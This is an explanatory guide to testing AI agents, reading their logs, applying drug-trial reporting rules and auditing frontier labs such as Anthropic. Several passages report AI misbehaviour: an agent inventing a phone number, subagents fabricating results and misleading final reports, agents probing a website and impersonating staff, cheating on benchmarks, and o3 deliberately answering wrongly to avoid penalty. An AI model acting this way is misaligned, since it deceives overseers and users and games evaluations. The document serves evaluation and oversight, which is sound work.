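| App: approved two-factor login requests | Apple blocks simulated clicks on such requests | Outside rule |
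| App: logged in to the developer account | Apple's login requirements | Outside rule |
| App: approved the release | The team required this to comply with Apple's policy | Outside rule |
| App: restarted OpenClaw | It had crashed | Infrastructure |
| App: suggested using login details the agent already had | The agent had lost track of them | Agent's failure |
| Research: repaired OpenClaw | A bug kept crashing the agent's sessions | Infrastructure |
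| Research: extended the deadline by 24 hours | The team wanted to see the agents' best work | Change to the test |
| Research: asked for clearer rewrites | The papers were almost unreadable | Agent's failure |

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that excusing the OpenClaw crash was a judgement call. Excusing it makes sense in a test of what the model can do. If the vendor also sells the scaffold, a buyer should count such a crash against the product, because the buyer's staff will have to restart it.

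The request for a rewrite should count as one of the agent's failures, because clear writing is part of producing a paper, although the study describes its interventions as logistical or as coming after the engineering was done. The deadline extension doesn't fit any of the three causes. A checker who changes the terms during a run should report the result before and after the change.

Counting only interventions can also make an agent that guesses look more independent than one that asks. Nobody stepped in over the invented phone number, so it didn't add to the count. The report therefore also needs a count of errors that nobody corrected.

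### Six working steps

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations. A checker can follow them in this order:

1. Write down which ability the test measures and what a success would mean. The app test measured whether an agent could get a simple app through Apple's process, not whether it could write a good one. Some of the argument about the C compiler and Cursor's browser arose because their makers hadn't done this clearly.
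2. Rehearse everything up to the first step that can't be undone. Report how many rehearsals there were and how far they went, or a vendor could pass off its failures as dry runs.
3. Watch the run as it happens, with a second agent that flags unusual actions. Reading the log later can't recall an email. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff in October 2026, though they didn't reach any private data.
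4. Record each intervention when it happens, with the time, the reason and the exact words of any advice. The wording shows how much the person gave away. In the app test, a team member suggested reusing the old login details, but the agent got going again by finding a stored access key instead.
5. Analyse the log and publish it, so that outsiders can check the conclusions. Remove passwords first. One of the research agents had saved an access token among its project files.
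6. Report the cost, and separate setup, work and waiting. Someone whose agent checked for Apple's reply less often could publish a similar app for far less than the team paid.

### Reading a log that is too long to read

The log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take a person 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

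The checker should first make sure the log is complete. Several of the same researchers list what it should contain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It needs everything the agent received at the start, including the scaffold's settings and standing instructions. Without the instructions, a reader can't tell whether an action broke a rule. The log also needs every model reply, tool call and error message, and the final result with the grader's criteria and verdict.

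The next step is an automated search of the log. An ordinary program can list every action that reached the outside world, such as form entries, messages, payments and deletions. Comparing each form entry with the information people supplied would have exposed the phone number. An AI model can then read the whole log in pieces and answer narrow questions such as "Did the agent change a test?" or "Did it state a fact that nobody gave it?" *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a search of this kind through 2.5 billion tokens from 21,730 runs. The search found agents looking up the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and misusing credit cards when booking flights.

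If the checker is looking for rare, serious events such as a deleted database, the search should flag too much rather than too little, because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm but won't see an event the search missed.

False alarms matter more when the flags affect a score. A model's "time horizon" is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR said the gap made it especially uncertain about the measurement.

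People should then read the beginning and end of the log, the steps around each intervention, everything the search flagged, and some stretches chosen at random. Random reading is good at finding frequent behavior. Reading 30 random stretches gives a 96% chance of seeing something the agent does in 10% of stretches, but only a 3% chance of seeing something it does in one stretch out of 1,000, so random reading would probably have missed the phone number.

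A checker can estimate how much the automated search misses by planting 20 made-up lapses in a copy of the log. If the search finds 15, it has missed a quarter of them. It probably misses a fair share of the real lapses too, perhaps more than a quarter, since real ones may be less obvious.

Finally, the checker compares the agent's report with the log. Each statement in the report should match a step in the log and, where possible, a record outside it. In the research test, the team found five cases of subagents inventing or misrepresenting results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. The agents' final reports were still misleading, because they cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient AI reviewing tool as important context, although the other reviews were much worse. Checking only that the verdict existed would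 have missed this problem.

Careful readers can still miss important behaviour in the logs, and Kapoor and colleagues say they may have done so in their own. The scaffold may also not record everything, such as help from the vendor's staff in another window. Readers tend to notice what they expect, as the research study acknowledges about its own team, so it helps to have a second reader who expects the opposite result.

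### Objections to relying on one long task

Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat an open-world evaluation exactly, and offer published logs as a partial remedy. Outsiders can use the logs to check what happened in one run, but not to learn what would happen in the next. A single run gives little information about the agent's success rate, so one failure is weak evidence that the agent can't do the task. The research result is somewhat stronger evidence because a second model failed in similar ways.

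They also concede that these tests can't rank products, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Repeating the task a year later doesn't give a clean comparison either, because the internet may by then contain more solutions for the agent to find, including published accounts of the first test. A buyer choosing between two agents needs a trial with many tasks.

Another objection is that the tests show an agent only at its best. Kapoor and colleagues suggest also reporting the success rate for a given budget, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts. How much the best case matters depends on who is harmed when the agent fails. A company that wants an agent to file its accounts can't ignore the failures. But a spammer can submit thousands of apps and ignore the rejections, so Apple needs to know what agents can do at their best. The team told Apple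 about its result four weeks before publishing.

The agent may also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the test, since models increasingly recognise tests anyway and future ones may read about CRUX online. They argue that awareness matters mainly in tests of how a model chooses to behave, because an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew about the test.

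That reply works for successes but not for failures, because a model can fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues' paper on log analysis cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid being penalised for doing too well.

Kapoor and colleagues suspect that an agent may have invented a phone number because it knew the team was counting its requests for help. If so, it might have asked for the number in ordinary use, or it might have guessed more often when nobody was watching. A vendor's claim that its agent "always asks when unsure" therefore needs evidence from everyday work. A buyer can get some by using the agent normally for a few weeks, without mentioning a test or a score, and then searching the logs for facts that nobody supplied.

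## Rules that drug trials use and agent tests could adopt

Drug companies, like vendors of AI agents, test their own products and profit from good results. Medical researchers have spent decades learning how such tests go wrong, and several of the rules that drug trials now use would improve agent tests at little cost.

### How drug makers' evidence misled doctors

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA's files with the medical journals. A group led by Erick Turner did this in 2008 for 12 antidepressants and 74 trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those reached the journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look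 effective, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive. The drugs' average benefit also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* found that, in a larger set of 105 trials, ten negative ones appeared positive when published because the articles left out unfavourable results or replaced the primary outcome, the measure meant to decide the trial, with a secondary one. Companies also published some trials only in articles that combined several. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* counted 23 such trials among Turner's 74, and the articles gave a separate comparison with placebo for only 22% of them. A vendor that publishes one average for all its customers hides its failures in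 the same way.

### Preregistration and full reporting

Medicine's main remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a trial's plan, including its primary outcome, before running it. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%) did, and all 25 had been registered before publication. Twelve of the 25 had a positive result on some other heart-related measure, so almost half might have been reported as successes if they had not declared a primary outcome.

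Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. They found that placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, so tougher comparisons probably don't explain it. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a new drug's benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so those trials can't have been entered in the registry before they started. Registering later could still have stopped their researchers from changing the primary outcome after seeing the results.

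Reporting of antidepressant trials has also become more accurate. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the 2008 results with 30 trials of newer drugs. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell by half. The newer trials were about three times as large, so registration may not explain all of the improvement.

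A registered plan helps only if someone compares it with the published report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. In 58 of them, the researchers departed from their plan without saying so, adding an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial. The rules allow researchers to change an outcome if they disclose it, so many of these changes may have been harmless. Goldacre and colleagues sent 58 correction letters to the journals, which published only 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

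Tests of AI leave at least as much room for choice. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated a test of whether language models show "anchoring", the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Vaccaro created 2,430 versions of the test by varying the model, the instructions, the questions and the handling of extreme answers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

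Vaccaro proposes a registration form for such experiments. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full instructions, the primary outcome, and rules for refusals and retries. They would also record how many versions of the instructions they tried beforehand, because they may have chosen the final version for giving the result they wanted. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a similar procedure for AI evaluations generally in *PREP-Eval*, and compare developers' incentives with those of drug companies. Evaluators could still change their plans, but would have to record and justify each change. Carro and colleagues warn that forms completed only after a test can make questionable practices look respectable.

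Few evaluators seem to register their plans. None of the 635 benchmarks in the *Evaluation Cards* database (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) had a link to a preregistration, and none of the results for agents had a test plan. Some plans may be missing from the database, but a buyer who asks for one shouldn't expect the vendor to have it ready.

A vendor could register a test of a refund agent in a few sentences:

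> We will run version 4.1, with the attached settings, on 60 refund requests drawn at random from those that arrive in March. Our primary outcome is the share of all started runs that leave the correct amount in the payment system. We tried 14 sets of instructions on February's requests before choosing this one. We will repeat a run only if our own network fails. We will publish the result by 30 April, whatever it is.

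The vendor can post its test plan on a public registry such as OSF, which records the date. A buyer then needs perhaps half an hour to check that the published report has the same version, number of runs and primary outcome as the plan.

Critics of preregistration point out that a researcher can explore widely first and register only what worked. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest people can lie about their earlier attempts, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. Publishing the code lets anyone rerun an AI experiment and check whether the reported result is repeatable. Some think this is enough, but it doesn't show how many other versions the researcher tried and dropped. A more serious limitation of preregistration, which *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* acknowledges, is that a registered plan may measure the wrong thing. A vendor could register "calls answered"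 as its primary outcome and report it faithfully without telling the buyer whether callers got what they needed.

### Counting every run that starts

Patients drop out of drug trials, sometimes because the drug made them ill. If researchers analyse only those who finish, a harmful drug can look safe. Researchers are therefore expected to count everyone they assigned to each treatment, a rule called "intention to treat". They are also expected to publish a diagram showing how many people left at each stage and why. Kaplan and Irvin found such diagrams in 17% of the earlier heart trials and 56% of the later ones.

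For an agent, the equivalent is a count of what happened to every run. These figures are invented:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Started | 120 |
| Stopped because the agent couldn't log in | 9 |
| Stopped by the vendor's engineer | 7 |
| Reached the spending limit | 8 |
| Finished and graded | 96 |
| Succeeded | 78 |

A vendor could advertise 81% by dividing the 78 successes by the 96 finished runs, but the success rate is 78 out of all 120 runs, or 65%. If the tester had supplied the wrong password in the nine failed logins, and the plan excluded such mistakes, the rate would be 78 out of 111, or 70%. When nobody knows why runs are missing, the buyer can calculate a range of possible rates. Here it runs from 65%, if all 24 unfinished runs would have failed, to 85%, if all would have succeeded, which is wide enough to be a good reason to ask for the logs.

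### Assigning tasks at random

Many vendors claim that their agent makes employees faster. Comparing employees who use it with those who don't is a poor test, because keen users may have been faster anyway, and people tend to give an agent the tasks that suit it. Random assignment removes both problems, apart from chance differences.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They predicted beforehand that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

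This often-quoted result applies to the tools of early 2025. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

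Missing tasks can shrink a measured saving or even reverse it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team has 80 easy tasks, which take one hour by hand and 0.8 hours with an agent, and 20 hard ones, which take ten hours by hand and five with the agent. The average is 2.8 hours by hand and 1.64 with the agent, a saving of 41%. If the team leaves the hard tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 20%. If it includes them but employees give up on them whenever they have to work by hand, the average for finished tasks is one hour by hand and 1.64 hours with the agent. The agent then seems to make tasks take 64% longer, although it is faster at every task.

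Asking employees how much time they save is much easier than running a trial, but their answers may be far off. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median estimates were three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value of work produced. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR also examined seven people who reported at least ten times the value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

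METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Participants all had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, and it measures the gain from using a newer model, not from using AI at all. Buyers often face the same choice, because their staff already use an AI tool that the vendor wants to replace.

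A buyer needs random assignment mainly when people work with the agent. An agent working alone can do the same tasks as the current tool, but an employee who has already done a task will be faster the second time. The buyer can have employees list their tasks for the next month, then draw lots just before each task starts to decide whether they use the agent for it. The results include every listed task, even those left unfinished. Calendars or work records are the best source for task times, because some of METR's participants found it hard to say how long a task took when they did something else while the agent worked.

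### Measuring the outcome that matters

A surrogate outcome is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Doctors used to give some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. The harm was so large that Kaplan and Irvin left the trial off their chart as an extreme outlier. The drug torcetrapib also improved a surrogate, patients' cholesterol, but *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints* reports that patients who took it had about a 58% higher risk of death than those who took only a standard cholesterol drug.

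Vendors of coding agents often quote how much code their customers produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Their coding activity, in saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code and by up to 180% once they also had autonomous agents. But the same programmers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. The number of new apps in popular app stores also rose, but downloads didn't rise to match.

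Unlike the heart drugs, the AI tools improved the outcome that mattered, just by much less than the surrogate suggested. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, since someone still has to review, test and release the code. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows what that implies. If AI-assisted coding X and human work H matter equally, output is

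Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When coding and human work are both at 1, output is 1. If coding rises to 2.8 (an increase of 180%) and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited coding would raise it by at most 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, so the closeness to the measured 30% is partly luck.

The study wasn't randomised, and programmers who adopt AI early may differ from others in ways the matching didn't account for. But Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in records from 718 companies. After companies adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

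For most agents, the buyer can replace the vendor's measure with one closer to the goal:

| Easy to count | Closer to what the buyer wants |
|---|---|
| Support tickets closed | Customers who don't come back with the same problem within two weeks |
| Appointments booked | Patients who arrive at the right time for the right treatment |
| Code changes accepted | Changes still in use after three months without repairs |
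| Invoices processed | Invoices paid correctly, with no later dispute |

The measures on the right take longer to collect, so a buyer in a hurry can use the ones on the left if a sample shows that the two agree. For example, if 45 of 50 customers with closed tickets say their problem is solved, counting closed tickets is reasonable for now. The buyer should repeat the check after the vendor learns which measure the buyer is using, because the vendor may then tune the agent to close tickets faster.

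### Testing in phases and keeping the raw records

Companies usually test a drug for safety in a small group, then for signs that it works in more patients, and finally in large comparisons. Early results tend to be too optimistic. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that very large trials usually gave less favourable results than earlier, smaller trials, although large and small trials agreed on average once later small trials were included.

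One likely reason is luck, which also inflates the best of a vendor's benchmark scores. If a buyer tries ten agents on 20 tasks each, and every agent has a true success rate of 60%, the highest scorer will complete about 76% of its tasks on average. On new tasks, its expected success rate is still 60%. A second phase with fresh tasks is therefore worth running even when the first looks convincing.

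Phases also limit the damage an agent can do. A company buying an agent to pay invoices might proceed like this:

1. Run the agent on copies of old invoices, with no access to real money.
2. Let it prepare payments for new invoices while staff continue to do the work themselves, and compare the two.
3. Let it pay a random tenth of invoices under $500, with a person approving each payment.
4. Remove the approval for small payments, and extend the agent's use gradually.

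The company should decide beforehand what result it needs before taking each step, such as no payment to a wrong account in 300 invoices. Otherwise people who have spent months on the project will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

The company should keep the raw records at every phase. Turner's group could correct the journals only because the FDA had the results of every trial, with the outcomes the companies had originally chosen. For an agent, the raw records are the logs, the bill, the graders' individual verdicts and the final state of the files or database. They are most useful if the buyer collects them, because a vendor may edit or withhold its own. Even evaluators with unusual access can't always show readers the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

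### Monitoring after release

A drug can cause harm that its makers' trials were too small or too short to reveal. All the treatments in Kaplan and Irvin's sample already had FDA approval, yet 22 of the 25 later trials found no significant effect on the primary outcome. One of the 25 tested the hormones oestrogen and progestin and found that they increased heart disease.

Rare errors by an agent are just as easy to miss. If an agent pays the wrong supplier once in 1,000 runs, a trial of 120 runs has only an 11% chance of catching it. In 5,000 runs of normal use, the error is almost certain to occur at least once, but the company will learn of it only if someone looks. Other problems appear with wider use. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 programmers. By May 2026 individual programmers were still producing more with AI, but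 review times, bugs and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The data had no randomised comparison group, so AI may not have caused all of the increase.

A buyer can monitor an agent by checking 50 randomly chosen pieces of its work each month. Suppose the agent's success rate was 90% at purchase, and the buyer investigates whenever 40 or fewer of the 50 are correct. If the rate falls to 75%, the buyer has about an 84% chance of catching the drop in the first month. If the rate is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5% each month, or 26% over a year, so an alarm should lead to a second sample before anyone cancels the contract. The buyer should also keep a list of serious errors, because the monthly average can stay high even if the agent occasionally deletes a customer's records.

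### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug's formula stays the same for decades, so a trial that takes five years is still useful when it ends, but many agents change every month. One participant in METR's first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the slowdown was believable at the time of the trial but much harder to believe months later, because the models had improved so much. A buyer therefore needs short tests that are easy to repeat. When the vendor releases a new version, the buyer can rerun a small set of tasks and do a full trial only if the results have clearly changed.

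Drug trials hide from patients and doctors which treatment each patient gets. Agent tests may also have to hide the test itself because, unlike a pill, an agent or its vendor's staff can sometimes detect that a test is under way. Random checks of everyday work hide the test fairly well.

Agent tests are cheap to run, so anyone can repeat a suspicious result in an afternoon, which is impossible with a heart trial. But a vendor can also try many settings and publish only the best score. Vaccaro argues that low cost makes preregistration necessary, since money no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. This is a reply to some economists, who have argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

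Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) argue in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that ordinary preregistration isn't enough, because a researcher can secretly run the whole experiment before registering it. They propose registering the plan and then running it on the next suitable model to be released, which nobody can have tried yet. They tested this on 20 models with two questions whose true answers they knew. Rigged set-ups that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next about 73% of the time. They also registered their own study, in which six of the seven set-ups that had produced false results on the previous model failed to do so on the next one.

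A buyer considering today's agent can't wait for the next one, but the same idea works with tasks. In the refund example, the vendor registers its plan in February and tests the agent on requests that arrive in March. The vendor can't have tuned the agent on requests that didn't exist yet, though it may have used very similar ones.

Agents also have no equivalent of the FDA, which sees all the trials before a company can sell a drug. Outsiders can't repeat Turner's comparison for a coding agent because nobody holds a complete list of the vendor's tests. A buyer has to ask for unpublished tests, and can't be sure of getting them all. Independent repetition is also rare. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold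 about half the time.

Finally, full trial rules would be excessive for many agent purchases, because a weak agent often loses the buyer only money, whereas patients can die if a drug works poorly. If an agent costs $500 a month and the buyer can cancel after three months, the buyer risks at most $1,500 in fees, so a $4,000 trial makes little sense unless mistakes or set-up would be expensive. The buyer could run a cheap trial by using the agent on a random half of the work for those three months and counting every task. Buyers should test an agent that gives medical advice or controls large payments much more strictly, even if its subscription costs the same.

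## Commissioning or reading an independent audit

Some vendor claims require an audit because only someone with access to the vendor's records can check them. If a vendor says its agent resolved, without human help, 70% of the two million support tickets its customers received last quarter, a buyer can test the agent on its own tickets but can't verify the figure for all customers. Outsiders also can't count the runs behind a published success, find out what data the vendor trained its model on, or confirm how the vendor's staff use the agent. Few buyers will ever commission an audit, but a vendor may send them one to read.

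### Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, proposes three figures for the public to follow: how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models.

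Anyone can check Anthropic's claim about the elliptic-curve seeds, but nobody outside the company can repeat the 26% estimate, because the work is confidential. An auditor would need these records:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The definition of "led", with the date of every change | Did Anthropic count the same thing in February and August? |
| A list of all the work done in each month, including abandoned projects | What is the 26% a share of? |
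| The rule for weighting projects | Does a small script count as much as a month of experiments? |
| The rating model's version and instructions, and every rating it gave | Did anyone discard or repeat ratings? |
| Logs and staff messages for a sample of the work | Who chose the goal, and who changed course when something failed? |

The ratings need the closest look, because fairly small errors can shift the result. Suppose Claude really led a share s of the work. The rating model wrongly credits Claude with a share a of the work that people led, and misses a share b of the work that Claude led. The measured share is then

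m = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

A measured share of 26% means a true share of 20% if both error rates are 10%, but about 35% if a is 2% and b is 30%.

Unless the rating model does worse than guessing, the measured share can't be smaller than the share of human-led work that the model wrongly credits to Claude. The measured share in February was below 1%, so that error rate was below 1% too. If it was still below 1% in August, Claude's true share was at least about 25%. But the ratings may have become harder to get right, because as Claude does more of the work on projects that people lead, it gets harder to tell who is leading.

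The auditor should therefore have people rate a random sample from each month without seeing the model's ratings. About 300 pieces of work would be enough to estimate August's share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If two people each spend 20 minutes on every piece, rating the August sample takes 200 hours.

Even if an auditor confirmed the 26% figure, readers could easily misread it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an assessment inside Anthropic in which METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Both findings can be true if Claude mostly leads more routine projects, or if its supervisors still make the important decisions. The auditor should therefore report the share separately for each kind of work.

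### An audit protocol

Anyone commissioning an audit should settle eight points in writing before the auditor starts. Readers of a finished audit can look for the same points. Many of the examples below come from METR's assessment inside Anthropic, published on 5 November.

1. Scope and claim. Write the claim as one sentence, with the version, the dates and the rule for counting. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers AI companies' current safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and many sales claims have the same fault. The report should also list anything the vendor withdraws along the way. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between safety and improving its models, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

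2. Independence and payment. Agree on a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and have every auditor declare shares, job offers and close personal ties. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

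3. Access. List the model versions, logs, staff and raw results the auditor will get, and let the auditor choose whom to interview. METR had staff equal to about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The terms have to suit the auditor too, since ARC Prize stayed away from Claude Fable 5 over data retention.

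4. Sampling. The auditor, not the vendor, draws the sample from a complete list. In the support example, 300 random tickets would measure a 70% rate to within about five points. To find out whether the list is complete, the auditor also has to start from somewhere else, for example by taking 50 complaints from customers' own files and looking for them on the vendor's list.

5. Corrections. The vendor sees a draft and has two weeks to correct factual errors, with evidence. It can't change the conclusions, but it can publish a reply. The auditor keeps a record of every change.

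6. Redactions. The vendor may remove trade secrets and personal data. The auditor may disclose that it did so, describe the missing material in general terms, and state whether any conclusion depends on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that there was no redacted information important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.

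7. Confidence. The auditor gives a range as well as a verdict. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than the interval shows.

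8. Expiry date. An audit of an agent should lapse when the vendor changes the model or scaffold, or after six months if nothing changes. The vendor may keep quoting it after that, but only with the date and the version.

Interviews and surveys can be weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew partly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR (2026) found that the survey offered little evidence because of its small size, its framing and its coarse questions. Similarly, an auditor of a support agent could hear from 16 satisfied engineers and still know very little about how well the agent handles tickets.

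### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on the dangers its models pose. The second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

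METR reviewed this part of the report in October. The review concerned the risk of catastrophic harm, not Claude's performance as a product, so a vendor can't cite it as evidence that an agent built on Claude works. It is still a useful example of how to write and read an audit.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by saying that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes and left the conclusions as they were.

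METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. Anthropic could truthfully announce that METR agreed with it, but a reader who knew only that would not realize the conclusion might soon stop applying, since limited capabilities offer no protection once the models improve. Safeguards might still work on a more capable model.

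METR also criticised Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true.

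The terms had changed by the time METR published its November assessment:

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the risk from misaligned models low? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? |
| Material | The internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
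| Answer | Probably, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited | About twice as fast, with high uncertainty |

Anthropic could have blocked the earlier review, but it was published without redactions. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from the later assessment, because METR had seen far more confidential material the second time. A report may therefore have no redactions because its auditor saw little confidential material.

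The November work also shows how much a public summary can leave out. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the factor were 1.2.

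METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same inside access, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low. It adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What standards and certificates cover

A vendor's claim that an audit "follows NIST guidance" or that its agent "is certified" means little until the reader knows what the standard covers.

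In January 2026, NIST issued draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, covering how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models. Readers can use it to spot missing information, such as the settings behind a score. NIST doesn't certify anyone for following it, and a test that follows it closely may still have little to do with the buyer's work.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has a standard for third-party evaluations called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's independence, access and transparency, much like points 2, 3 and 6 of the protocol above. An evaluation that meets these conditions may still address the wrong question or use a weak test.

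*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of safety and security at leading AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Readers of product audits can also use the scale to consider what a dishonest vendor could have hidden. METR's October review would rank low, since the reviewers had only a document that Anthropic had written. The levels describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's findings, so an audit at the highest level may still find that the product is poor.

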